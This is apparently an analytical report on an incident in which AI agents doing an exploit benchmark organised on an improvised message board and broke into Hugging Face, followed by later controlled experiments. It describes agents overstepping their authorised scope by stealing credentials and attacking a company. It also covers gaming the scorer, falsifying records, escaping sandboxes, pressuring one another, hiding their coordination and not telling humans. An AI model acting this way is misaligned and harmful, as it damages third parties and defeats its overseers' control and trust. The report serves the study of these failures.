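When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July in notes on a talk OpenAI gave about the incident.

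The discovery came through a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Agents had taken administrator control of the rebuilt Artifactory on 13 July. On 19 July, agents broke out of Artifactory onto the machine running it and spread through connected parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but it set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs.

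While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which meant that the two companies had been working on the same incident.

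OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model. OpenAI and METR published their full reports on 26 August.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* added more evidence on 25 September. For it, outside researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left on public web services. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings. The researchers and OpenAI both date the agents' first access to the internet to 8 July.

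## How did the agents organise their work?

METR and OpenAI both describe the agents on the July message board as coordinating, which can mean at least three things. Agents share information when one can use what another has found. They divide labour when they take different parts of a job. They make a joint decision when they agree on one course of action and none acts against it. The July agents shared information on a very large scale, and some divided labour in ways that changed what others worked on. Their joint decisions were much weaker, and sometimes consisted only of one agent announcing a plan and no others objecting in time.

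### From folder names to mailboxes

At first the board was a list of folder names in the package service. The tool agents normally used to read the list sorted it in reverse alphabetical order, so they began each message with "zz" to keep it above the ordinary entries. METR thinks PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board, may have got the idea from a stored repository that happened to be named "zzhacked".

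After the "zz" there was usually a word for the kind of message, such as "ask", "answer" or "info", then the sender's name and often the recipient's. In many messages, the sender also told the recipient how to label its reply so that the sender could find it. Several agents took their names from their tasks, which helped agents with the same task recognise one another. METR at first doubted that a name always referred to the same agent, but traced messages back to transcripts and concluded that it usually did.

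The board's first message gave almost no context. METR expected other agents to struggle to understand messages like this, but it often saw them understand at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. If so, a group of very different models might take longer to develop a common language. PHASEONE10841 did not fully realise that it had started the messaging. When other agents began posting, it concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time.

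The agents conversed with each other. One asked another, LIBRAW42535, for an exploit that LIBRAW42535 had claimed to have. LIBRAW42535 replied that its exploit was for different software, but offered to review the first agent's work if that agent sent the details.

A folder name can hold only a short text, so to share a file an agent had to cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and post each one separately. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted 5,161 files this way, using 972,978 entries, or about 190 per file. Many agents had scripts for sending and collecting the pieces. Still, 1,366 of the 5,855 files that METR identified in its whole copy of the board were incomplete or damaged, in some cases apparently because the sender had stopped partway through.

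The main list had so many entries that it became slow to use. On the evening of 9 July, when the list had reached 14 megabytes, an agent called AIC71C created a folder as its personal mailbox. The agent announced this on the board, but no agent ever left a message in the mailbox.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same idea, apparently without having seen the earlier mailbox. It told other agents to put their replies inside its folder. Within minutes it looked for a mailbox where it could write to 23619B, an agent with the same task, but 23619B had not made one. 23619B first used 23619E's mailbox about five hours later. The first clear case of copying that METR found came a few hours after that, when an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and created its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. Nobody designed the convention for the group, and it spread only after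 agents could see that it worked.

### What the message counts include

METR sorted messages into types, mostly by their opening words. The table leaves out the files and about 75,000 entries that METR could not classify. METR suspects that most of these entries are also pieces of files.

| Type of message | Number, 7 to 13 July | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 | 53% |
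| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Each message has only one type, so these numbers can be added, and they total 70,288. METR also gives a total of 63,363 messages with meaningful content, which it describes as covering all the types. But that figure equals the sum of the first three rows, so it leaves out coordination and automated logs.

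A separate set of labels describes how agents sent their messages, and these labels overlap with the types and with one another. METR counted 24,778 messages sent to or from a named agent, 19,504 that used mailboxes and 429 with a valid signature. For example, a signed reply left in another agent's mailbox could carry all three labels but would count once in the table.

The count of 24,778 targeted messages is probably far too low. METR counted a message as targeted only if it opened with one of the usual words for a reply and also contained "to" or "from", which excludes a question put to a named agent. Even so, targeted messages make up about 35 per cent of the total in the table, which means that agents were answering one another as well as posting announcements.

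The coordination count covers only messages that open with words such as "hold", "assign", "claim", "plan" or "veto". One assignment that METR quotes opens with the marker for a reply, so METR's rules would put it under information and ideas. The share of messages that tried to direct other agents' work is therefore likely to be more than 5 per cent. The count also includes instructions that everyone ignored.

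### Mistakes that everyone shared

The agents passed on false beliefs as well as discoveries. From 9 July, some noticed that their containers were occasionally reset to an earlier state. A reset also wiped an agent's recent memory, but its posts on the board remained. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Others began to back up their notes on the board because of the resets.

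Agents wanted to know what caused the resets, partly because they hoped a reset would restore a damaged target or erase part of their record. An early theory was that memory errors caused the resets, but other agents then reported resets with no unusual memory use. Another agent claimed to see a regular pattern and told a team to prepare for the next wave of resets. The wave did not come at the predicted time, and other agents quickly rejected the theory.

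After this apparent correction, the agents made a similar mistake. Two large waves came around midnight at the start of 11 July, and an agent called ARC23991NEW assumed that the interval between them would repeat. It warned other agents, and some brought their plans forward, but again no wave arrived at the predicted time. The agents had no working system for logging resets automatically until an agent called NEWSIG later set one up. As far as METR could tell, this revealed one fairly minor detail of how the resets worked.

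The agents wasted much more effort by wrongly believing that the scorer would check how they had got their flags. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours but kept looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI was not running.

More communication did not correct this error, because agents could not post to the board whether they had passed. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Hundreds of agents could therefore repeat the same belief to one another without any of them having tested it.

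### PHASEONE[big] and the division of labour

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but far more budget left, and it asked for that agent's notes. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The file led directly to a division of labour, because PHASEONE[big] learned from it that other agents had already inspected one piece of source code and did not inspect that code again.

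PHASEONE[big] was "poisoned", the agents' word for an agent that had already seen its flag by cheating. The agents thought that the scorer would find the flag in such an agent's transcript and fail the agent. PHASEONE[big] therefore looked for a general way to make a pass look honest, and a way to hide that an agent had seen its flag too early. It had agents work on three approaches: replacing the target with an easier version, falsifying the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. METR believes that these efforts made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

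One agent reasoned that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, and that it should delegate instead of taking responsibility for everything itself. On the morning of 9 July, it split one problem among itself and two other agents and told them which parts to leave alone. For longer projects, it appointed an owner, which could give parts of the work to others.

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. The share fell from nearer 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as PHASEONE[big] became less active and other coordinators became busier. METR also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent, but even 15 per cent would be a large share for one agent to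 reach.

Around nine in ten assignments came from agents other than PHASEONE[big], which did not command the group and could not make anyone accept the assignments it sent. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those who directed agents to separate "lanes" of the Hugging Face attack, and PHASEONE[big] was not a main organiser of that work. It asked a few agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the targets in the test, although it thought a connection unlikely. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest while the attack continued without it.

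The agents still duplicated plenty of work. At least three seem to have found a way to falsify part of their records before the agent whose version the others adopted did. METR isn't sure why the earlier versions did not spread. Two of those agents do not seem to have posted a package with instructions that others could easily use, and the third one's run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. METR's reconstructed times may also be wrong. Two days later, one agent published an improved version, and within half an hour another had developed an alternative with a different approach.

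The agents did divide their work, since assignments changed what particular agents did, but it is less certain that this made the group more efficient. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents towards their goals and how much merely distracted them. The agents spent effort on assigning work, reporting and settling conflicts as well as on research, and nobody has measured how much effort the coordination took.

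### Experiments at an agent's own expense

The agents could get some of the information they were looking for only if one of them risked its own task in what METR calls a "self-risking experiment". An agent working alone would have had little reason to try this, since its run might have ended before it could use the result.

In one series of experiments, the agents tried to get information about the scorer. An agent called 49903 suggested that agents about to submit their answers could leave behind something that would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this might fail its own task if a malfunction interrupted the grading, and only the other agents would benefit if it worked. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on 9 July. Some set off their own alarms by accident and had to apologise to the board. A few got a report back from the scorer, but these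 early reports usually showed only that something had read the flag.

When 49903 was about to submit its own answer, it considered a more ambitious version of the experiment but decided that the risk to its task was too high. It removed the device minutes before submitting.

The idea then largely faded until PHASEONE[big] made it a priority, assigned the project to several agents in turn and told them to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. None of the attempts on 10 July seems to have worked. Early on 11 July, an agent called URI23816B agreed to take part, and perhaps a dozen others sent it files and suggestions. After it submitted, the board received the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which was part of what the agents were looking for. The effort took about two days, and the agents divided the labour, with different ones proposing the experiment, reviving it, finding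 the volunteer and supplying the tools.

In another series, agents were asked to disable their own targets in the hope that easier versions would replace them. If that did not happen, an agent could not get its original target back and would almost certainly fail. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

Some recruiters pressed reluctant agents hard. KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the benefit to the others were reasons to take part. It appears to have decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did.

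An agent called EARLY[big] had even more to give up because it had a very large part of its budget left. It objected that ending its run would give the team information but forfeit its own chance. Other agents told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably near zero already. METR found this case late in its investigation and could not determine how the experiment turned out.

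The recruiters' argument was false, because a poisoned agent had the correct flag and could have passed by submitting it. As METR reconstructs the message to KAM1196A, the sender asked for a deliberately wrong answer instead. Agents that agreed to such requests may have given up a pass because the whole group was wrong about the scorer.

Some agents stopped running after they took part in experiments. On 9 July, agent 53927 agreed to try to force a container reset and report back, but its transcript ends right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that 53927 was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, another agent called off an experiment in falsifying records after all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding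 16 hours. METR did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

In both cases the surviving agents learned from the failure and changed their behaviour. This required a channel that outlasted the failed agents, and other agents that were paying attention when the reports stopped.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that shared files and computers could easily interfere with one another's work, so they developed a small vocabulary to prevent this. They used "hold" to ask others to wait, "go" to give permission to proceed, and "veto" to block a proposal. An agent could also claim ownership of something that others were not supposed to change.

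These rules sometimes worked well. One team had stored a replacement for a target in the package service and agreed that only one agent, which METR calls B, should write to that file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It tested the copy, looked at how another agent had handled a similar emergency, and announced a countdown so that others could object. None did, so D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing to the file.

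This is as close as the agents came to a proper joint decision, with a rule, a reason for an exception, advance notice and acceptance afterwards. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset, but dropped the idea after agent 38148c vetoed it.

Holds also had some effect during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes JAN183411 asking the others to wait while it prepared to copy data, and quotes an agent reasoning that it should respect the request. But agents could ignore a hold. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold it was still observing. Another complained that OURC817C kept running programs on Hugging Face's servers that blocked its team's work, and had ignored requests to pause.

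Agents sometimes followed the procedure without reaching a group decision. One posted a fairly high-stakes proposal, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for a response. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. An agent in the middle of a command could easily have missed the message, so its silence was not evidence of agreement. OpenAI reports that one agent had paused over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face when another wrote "go" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although it came from a single peer.

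Conflicts over shared files could also undo work. One agent asked for a hold on changes to its repository, then found that another agent had changed it anyway, so that its next job would run the wrong thing. It could not tell whether the other agent had been careless or hostile, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto.

Anyone could post under any name, so a mix-up could set off an action that nobody intended. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered something by mistake. A different agent worried that such messages might be deliberate forgeries. At 07:33 CDA23, an important coordinating agent that day, posted a public key and a rule that future "go" messages would need a signature.

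An agent signs a message with a private key that only it holds, and others check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures can show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who that holder is. On the board, an agent could claim another agent's name when it first posted its key. METR found that at least 19 agents posted public keys, all within about two and a half hours on the morning of 13 July. Together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day, including 90 from CDA23. Three agents signed only one message each.

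METR calls the signing scheme effective, which seems generous because the scheme arrived after most of the agents had stopped running, and signed messages made up less than 1 per cent of those METR classified. Agents had organised nearly the whole attack with no way to verify one another's names. METR found some agents that checked signatures and then followed the instructions. It also found one that considered checking, apparently did not, and reported that it had acted on signed authority.

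## Why did agents with separate tasks join one attack?

According to METR, the agents had many different tasks, but most joined the attack on Hugging Face because they could not solve those tasks in the permitted way and were still trying to pass. The conventions on the board made it easier for the agents to work together, but don't explain why they all set out to break in.

### From an impossible task to the board

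An agent that cannot use its assigned bug looks for other ways to pass. ExploitGym's bugs are in real software, so the agent often thinks of downloading a different version of the program or searching online for instructions. Because it has no direct internet access, it turns to the package service. There it notices traces of other agents and eventually finds the board.

The agents on the board have different tasks but face the same problem. A way to fool the scorer would help all of them, while a trick that works on one program would help only a few. According to METR, this is why the agents put so much joint effort into the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about it.

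OpenAI's figures support the link between impossible tasks and the board. The 198 never-solved tasks were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks were discussed there.

Impossible tasks also keep agents running longer. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, perhaps before it has any reason to explore the package service. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, so part of the apparent effect of impossible tasks may come from the extra time. Comparing agents that ran equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks would help separate the two effects, but OpenAI's published figures do not include this comparison.

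An impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them had one of the 198 impossible tasks. The board had about 1,200 users, so more than 70 per cent of those 4,400 agents never used it.

### A check that OpenAI was not running

The agents did not need Hugging Face to get their flags. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent called c03220 suggested how the flags were generated. Another, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched c03220's suggestion.

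The agents held back because they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the flag. This was reasonable, since their instructions said that any approach that didn't use the specified bug would fail, and they had read the ExploitGym paper, in which AI judges make this kind of check. But OpenAI had left the judges out of its version of the test.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, an article proposing several layers of control for AI agents, write that the agents were trying to avoid "a check that did not exist". This mistake made the attack pointless, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a real check would have given the agents the same reason to study the scorer. To attack, the agents had to believe that the check existed and be willing to get around it. If they had known that there was no check, many would probably have submitted their flags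 and stopped. OpenAI's scores would then have been badly inflated, but the attack might not have happened.

The belief also helps explain why the agents chose Hugging Face. The site hosts records of AI agents attempting hacking tasks. The restricted dataset that PHASEONE10841 wanted on 9 July contained attempts at CyberGym by GLM-5, another company's model. Agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. Some also thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, or the targets themselves. METR could not determine whether they had good reason to think the targets might be there.

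### What the joining agents wanted

METR had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the peak hour for joining. Each agent that joined could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
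| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's own target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or between three and four motives per agent, and at least 86 agents had both of the two most common motives. The table is therefore better evidence of what the agents had in mind than of what made them act. METR's AI agents also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60 per cent it was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for about 30 per cent it was finding solutions or other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart because an agent might have wanted another agent's run for reasons other than finding a solution.

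Helping peers comes last in the table, but METR found that agents usually shared discoveries even with no clear benefit to their own task. It saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents may have helped one another without giving that as a reason for joining.

The sample leaves out the agents that began the search for credentials and those that joined in the afternoon. By 08:00, another agent had reproduced 38148c's first exploit and posted the result, and the agent MARB051 had set up a place on the board to organise the work. An agent arriving at that point could join with little effort, and many had no clear idea what they would gain. JAN183411, which ran the first command on a Hugging Face server that afternoon, reasoned that even logs of failed attempts "could have novel exploration". It also noted that it had plenty of budget left and could help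 others.

These findings differ from the early accounts. OpenAI's first public statement, as Lu and Bengio summarise it, described agents looking for ExploitGym solutions so they could cheat. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still uses Hugging Face as an example of models trying to find or steal a task's solution. METR concludes that learning to trick the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

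METR's account fits better with the fact that the agents already had correct flags. But the agents did also search for solutions. Of the 100 agents, 89 showed some interest in solutions or other runs, and the agents downloaded private test material. The difference matters for prevention, because protecting the answers better would not have removed the most common main motive.

### What the agents knew about the limits

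METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Misunderstanding of the assignment is therefore a poor explanation, at least for the agents in that sample.

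A few agents acted on their doubts. One worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. It called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but kept investigating with stolen credentials.

Agent 38148c vetoed the proposed email to a dataset's owner because it saw this as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to gain access. Yet it was willing to break into a company's servers, and nothing in its assignment would have let anyone predict this distinction.

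More often, agents noticed the problem and carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Lu and Bengio call this a rationalisation. The agent gave two reasons, but we cannot tell from its words alone whether either one changed its behaviour.

Some agents treated the board as an authority on what they were allowed to do. One found credentials for a cloud service, saw that no agent had posted a hold, and concluded that it was allowed to check what the credentials gave access to.

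Hardly any agents considered telling a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, and none did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another reasoned that it had no way to report anything externally, though it didn't look for one. An agent that saw a private key in some logs posted a request for urgent containment on the message board instead of telling a human.

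### Explanations from training

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also reviewed records of its training runs and found that training had rewarded several of the habits that appeared in July.

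One of these habits was trying to pass a task by any available means. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it should have, and used that control to change the time. OpenAI reports that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating was more ordinary, such as finding answers on public websites.

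Trained persistence may also have contributed. In the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's models rarely gave up and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. Persistence gives an agent more time to try things, including things it would not have tried at first, but it does not explain why an agent would choose to attack another company.

Training to cooperate could explain why the agents so readily worked together. OpenAI thinks its models learned to cooperate while using its collaboration tool and kept doing so where the tool was missing. In rare cases, agents in training used improvised channels instead, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Slocum and colleagues got a similar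 effect without training by including a line that told the test agent it had been trained to collaborate, which greatly increased its requests for help.

Agents may also have read messages from their peers as instructions. When KAM1196A first promised to take part in an experiment that would risk its own task, it reasoned, "We should obey collective." But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample showed an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for joining. That figure may undercount the agents that read messages as instructions, because a general call for help can work like one, particularly for an agent that has learned to cooperate.

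OpenAI trained the internal research model while an earlier message board existed, so the model may also have learned that other agents were likely to be nearby and that the package service was a good place to look for them. PHASEONE10841's reasoning shows no sign of this. The agent noted, apparently as a new idea, that folder names could carry messages. But a model can pick up a tendency in training without recalling where it came from. Agents also left notes in the service in May, before it had a message board, so they didn't need experience with a board to think of leaving messages there, though such experience may have made the idea more likely.

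Lu and Bengio suggest that models may pick up human drives even earlier in training, when they learn to continue text written by people, and that this could explain why some break safety rules to protect other AI systems. It might also explain why agents in July gave up their own chances in order to help others, but neither the METR nor the OpenAI investigation tested this.

### What the evidence cannot separate

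OpenAI had rewarded the internal research model for some forms of cheating, trained it to persist and to cooperate, and exposed it to an earlier board. OpenAI shows that several bad habits grew during training, but it has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked one of these influences. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much each influence contributed, or whether some mattered only in combination.

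Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so whatever was special about the internal research model's training was not necessary for taking part. However, they joined a board and an attack that agents running the internal model had mostly built, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have started either one. OpenAI also reports that "some" of its models used improvised channels during training, but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was among them.

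In the July runs, self-interest and helping others usually led to the same actions. A general way to fool the scorer would have benefited the agent that found it and everyone else on the board. The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are better evidence that agents were willing to help, but some of these agents believed they had little chance of passing anyway.

The effect of other agents' messages is hard to isolate. The same message board gave agents working exploits, requests for help, and evidence that hundreds of others were already taking part. An agent that joined after reading it may have been following a request, copying the others, or using a tool that had become available. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change one kind of message and keep the others the same.

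Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the internal research model, which mattered most. METR could not run the model during its investigation. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

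## What do controlled experiments with shared channels show?

OpenAI has closed off access to the model behind most of the July attack, so anyone testing an explanation of it has to use other models. Slocum and colleagues, the company AE Studio and OpenAI have all run such tests since. They usually give one agent at a time a hard or impossible task and count how often it uses a channel, or attacks a system, unrelated to its assignment.

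### An impossible task and a store full of notes

At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the incident as a chain of four steps: an agent probes the package service and leaves files in it, an agent asks others for help, an agent posts a working exploit, and another agent uses that exploit to reach Hugging Face. Slocum and colleagues built a small environment for each step and tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and two versions of GLM. They report only seven models for the last two steps because Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol either refused the hacking task or ran into filters. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each run contained the behaviour being tested, including its own runs, though the researchers also read many of the runs themselves.

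For the probing step, the agent has to fill gaps in a spreadsheet of blood tests using files on Google Drive, but it has no internet access. According to a note in the environment, the package server has access. In all 64 of its runs, GLM 5.2 tried to trick the server into fetching outside pages, and in seven it left test files in the store. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead in both, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing results would be dishonest.

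These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the environment contains little besides the server and the note points to it. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have concentrated on the server because they had few other things to try.

Asking for help was much rarer. In this experiment, the agent needed a missing protein file, while a script added scratch files suggesting that other agents were using similar ones. One GLM 5.2 agent wrote to another agent by name, asked it to upload the file and kept checking for a reply, but Slocum and colleagues found it hard to get any of the models to make such requests. These requests turn separate agents into a group, and in a large test a few can be enough. If one agent in a hundred asks for help, a batch of a thousand will produce about ten requests, and each request stays in the store for later agents to find.

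The low rate is also hard to interpret because some agents cheated on the experiment. They found a weakness in the experiment's commercial sandbox service, downloaded the environment's source code and read the scorer. They worked out that posting a request would raise their score, although this was the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure. Slocum and colleagues excluded the runs in which agents had read the code. They had little choice, but this may have lowered the rate, because the agents most willing to break rules may also be the most likely to contact others.

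In the sharing step, an agent gets an impossible capture-the-flag task and may find a message board where other agents are looking for internet access. How often agents posted exploits there depended mostly on whether they paid attention to the other agents. GLM 5.2 reasoned about the others in 2 per cent of runs, even after seeing obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92 per cent and often then shared the exploit.

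Slocum and colleagues expect agents to take more interest in one another as developers train them to work in groups. The gap between the two GLM versions fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it, since the versions may differ in many other ways. A developer who had tested only GLM 5.2 might have concluded that the message board was nearly harmless, which wasn't true for the next version.

In the last environment, the program the agent has to exploit is missing. The instructions mention that reference solutions are on Hugging Face, which the researchers simulate, and the message board already holds exploits for reaching the internet. Agents tried to cheat in nearly every run. They tried to escape the sandbox and take over other parts of the system, sometimes in ways the researchers had not meant to make possible. They rarely raised ethical objections while working. When the researchers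 asked them to reflect afterwards, the agents recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong.

A break-in is more tempting in this environment than it was in July, because the task's instructions give the location of the answers and the route to them is simpler. In July, most of the agents that METR sampled were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and many agents already had their flags. The experiment is good evidence that current models will try to steal an answer when they are given its location, but weaker evidence about why the July agents attacked.

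Slocum and colleagues compared different models, and runs with and without the line about being trained to collaborate. They do not report a version with a solvable task or one with an empty store, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the notes and how much from having an impossible task and a reachable server. The researchers also prepared the starting state for each step, so the experiment doesn't show how often one step would lead to the next.

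### Agents that doubted the environment

Agents in the reproduction often wrote that their task looked like a test or an artificial exercise. The most common guess was a test of honesty, to see whether they would invent an answer to a problem they couldn't solve. Others thought it measured their ability or creativity. In one run, GLM 5.2 decided it was in a constructed test of its abilities, which led it to try more inventive attacks. A few agents suspected a test of alignment, or whether they would behave as their developers intended. That suspicion would give them a reason to hold back.

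These beliefs shift the results in different directions, so there is no simple correction. Slocum and colleagues doubt that the beliefs are the main explanation, and point out that OpenAI's agents also knew they were working on ExploitGym. That comparison is limited, because the July agents knew their task was a test but attacked a real company.

GLM 5.3 occasionally went further and posted warnings to other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated, though no live agent was there to read them. In a connected group, such a warning could change the behaviour of every agent that saw it, whereas in a test of isolated agents it would affect only one run.

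### Searching for the behaviour automatically

The researchers built these environments by hand, knowing what had happened in July. They also tried using an auditing agent, which received only a general description of the behaviour. It invented a scenario and simulated the environment by writing the replies to the test agent's commands. GLM 5.2 was both the auditing agent and the test agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 again judged the result.

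This method produced all four behaviours, but requests for help again took by far the most attempts and accounted for most of the cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of independent attempts needed for an 80 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.2) / ln(1 − p)

For illustration, an auditor that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts needs 16 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds in 1 per cent needs 161. Slocum and colleagues then added a reviewing agent that studied each round of attempts and suggested ideas for the next. This cut the computation needed to reach an 80 per cent chance by a factor of 2.2.

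An automated search like this can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how common the behaviour is, because the auditor keeps changing the scenario until the behaviour appears. The search also depends on knowing in advance what to look for. Slocum and colleagues write that standard alignment tests don't measure most of these behaviours, and that they themselves have not solved how to anticipate them.

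### A forum that wants a secret in return

In November 2026, AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested whether agents would give up a secret in exchange for help. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* and HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* both report the results. Each test agent had to repair a broken pricing service and held a private token, with explicit instructions to keep the token secret. It could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered to help with the repair, but they asked for the token first and also asked the agent to run an installation script.

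In 181 trials with nine models, the test agents posted the token in 15 per cent of trials (about 27) and ran the script in 24 per cent (about 43). With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2 per cent and zero. Neither report gives the number of trials with the ordinary forum, but even if there were only 50, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap in script runs.

The cause of the gap is less clear. If nobody on the ordinary forum asked for the token or offered a script, the comparison mainly shows that some agents comply when asked. To measure the effect of a crowd, an experimenter would have to keep the demand the same and change only the number of agents making it.

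The models also differed widely, which the overall rates don't show. HeadTopics reports that most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. Suppose AE Studio divided the trials evenly, so that each model had about 20, and these two models produced 18 of the 27 leaks. Their leak rate would then be about 45 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the other seven models and 15 per cent overall. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so their results are incomplete.

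GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, but even if the trials were independent, its true rate of compliance could be nearly 6 per cent. TechRadar links the leaks to cheaper models, while Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, blames weaker safeguards in models that anyone can download. Nine models are too few to separate the effects of price, safeguards and developers' training methods.

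AE Studio also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of agents that received no threat. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance with 100 trials per group, but easily could with 40. The July agents joined their attack without any such threat, so threats may make this behaviour more likely but are not necessary for it.

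A smaller test more closely resembles what happened in July. In 49 runs, the instructions did not explicitly mention the forum, but 80 per cent of the agents opened it and 59 per cent (about 29 agents) signed up. Only three posted the token and five ran the script, so joining the forum was a poor predictor of obeying the other agents on it.

Most agents that broke the rules didn't volunteer the fact. Of the 43 that gave away the token, eight told their users without being asked, and of the 117 that ran the script, 15 did. (These totals are too large for the 181 main trials alone, so they must include other runs.) When the experimenters asked directly, all 43 admitted giving away the token and 109 of the 117 admitted running the script. Asking an agent what it has done therefore seems an easy and useful check, at least for models that haven't been told or trained to hide it, although it comes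 too late to keep the token secret.

### OpenAI's honeypot tests one agent at a time

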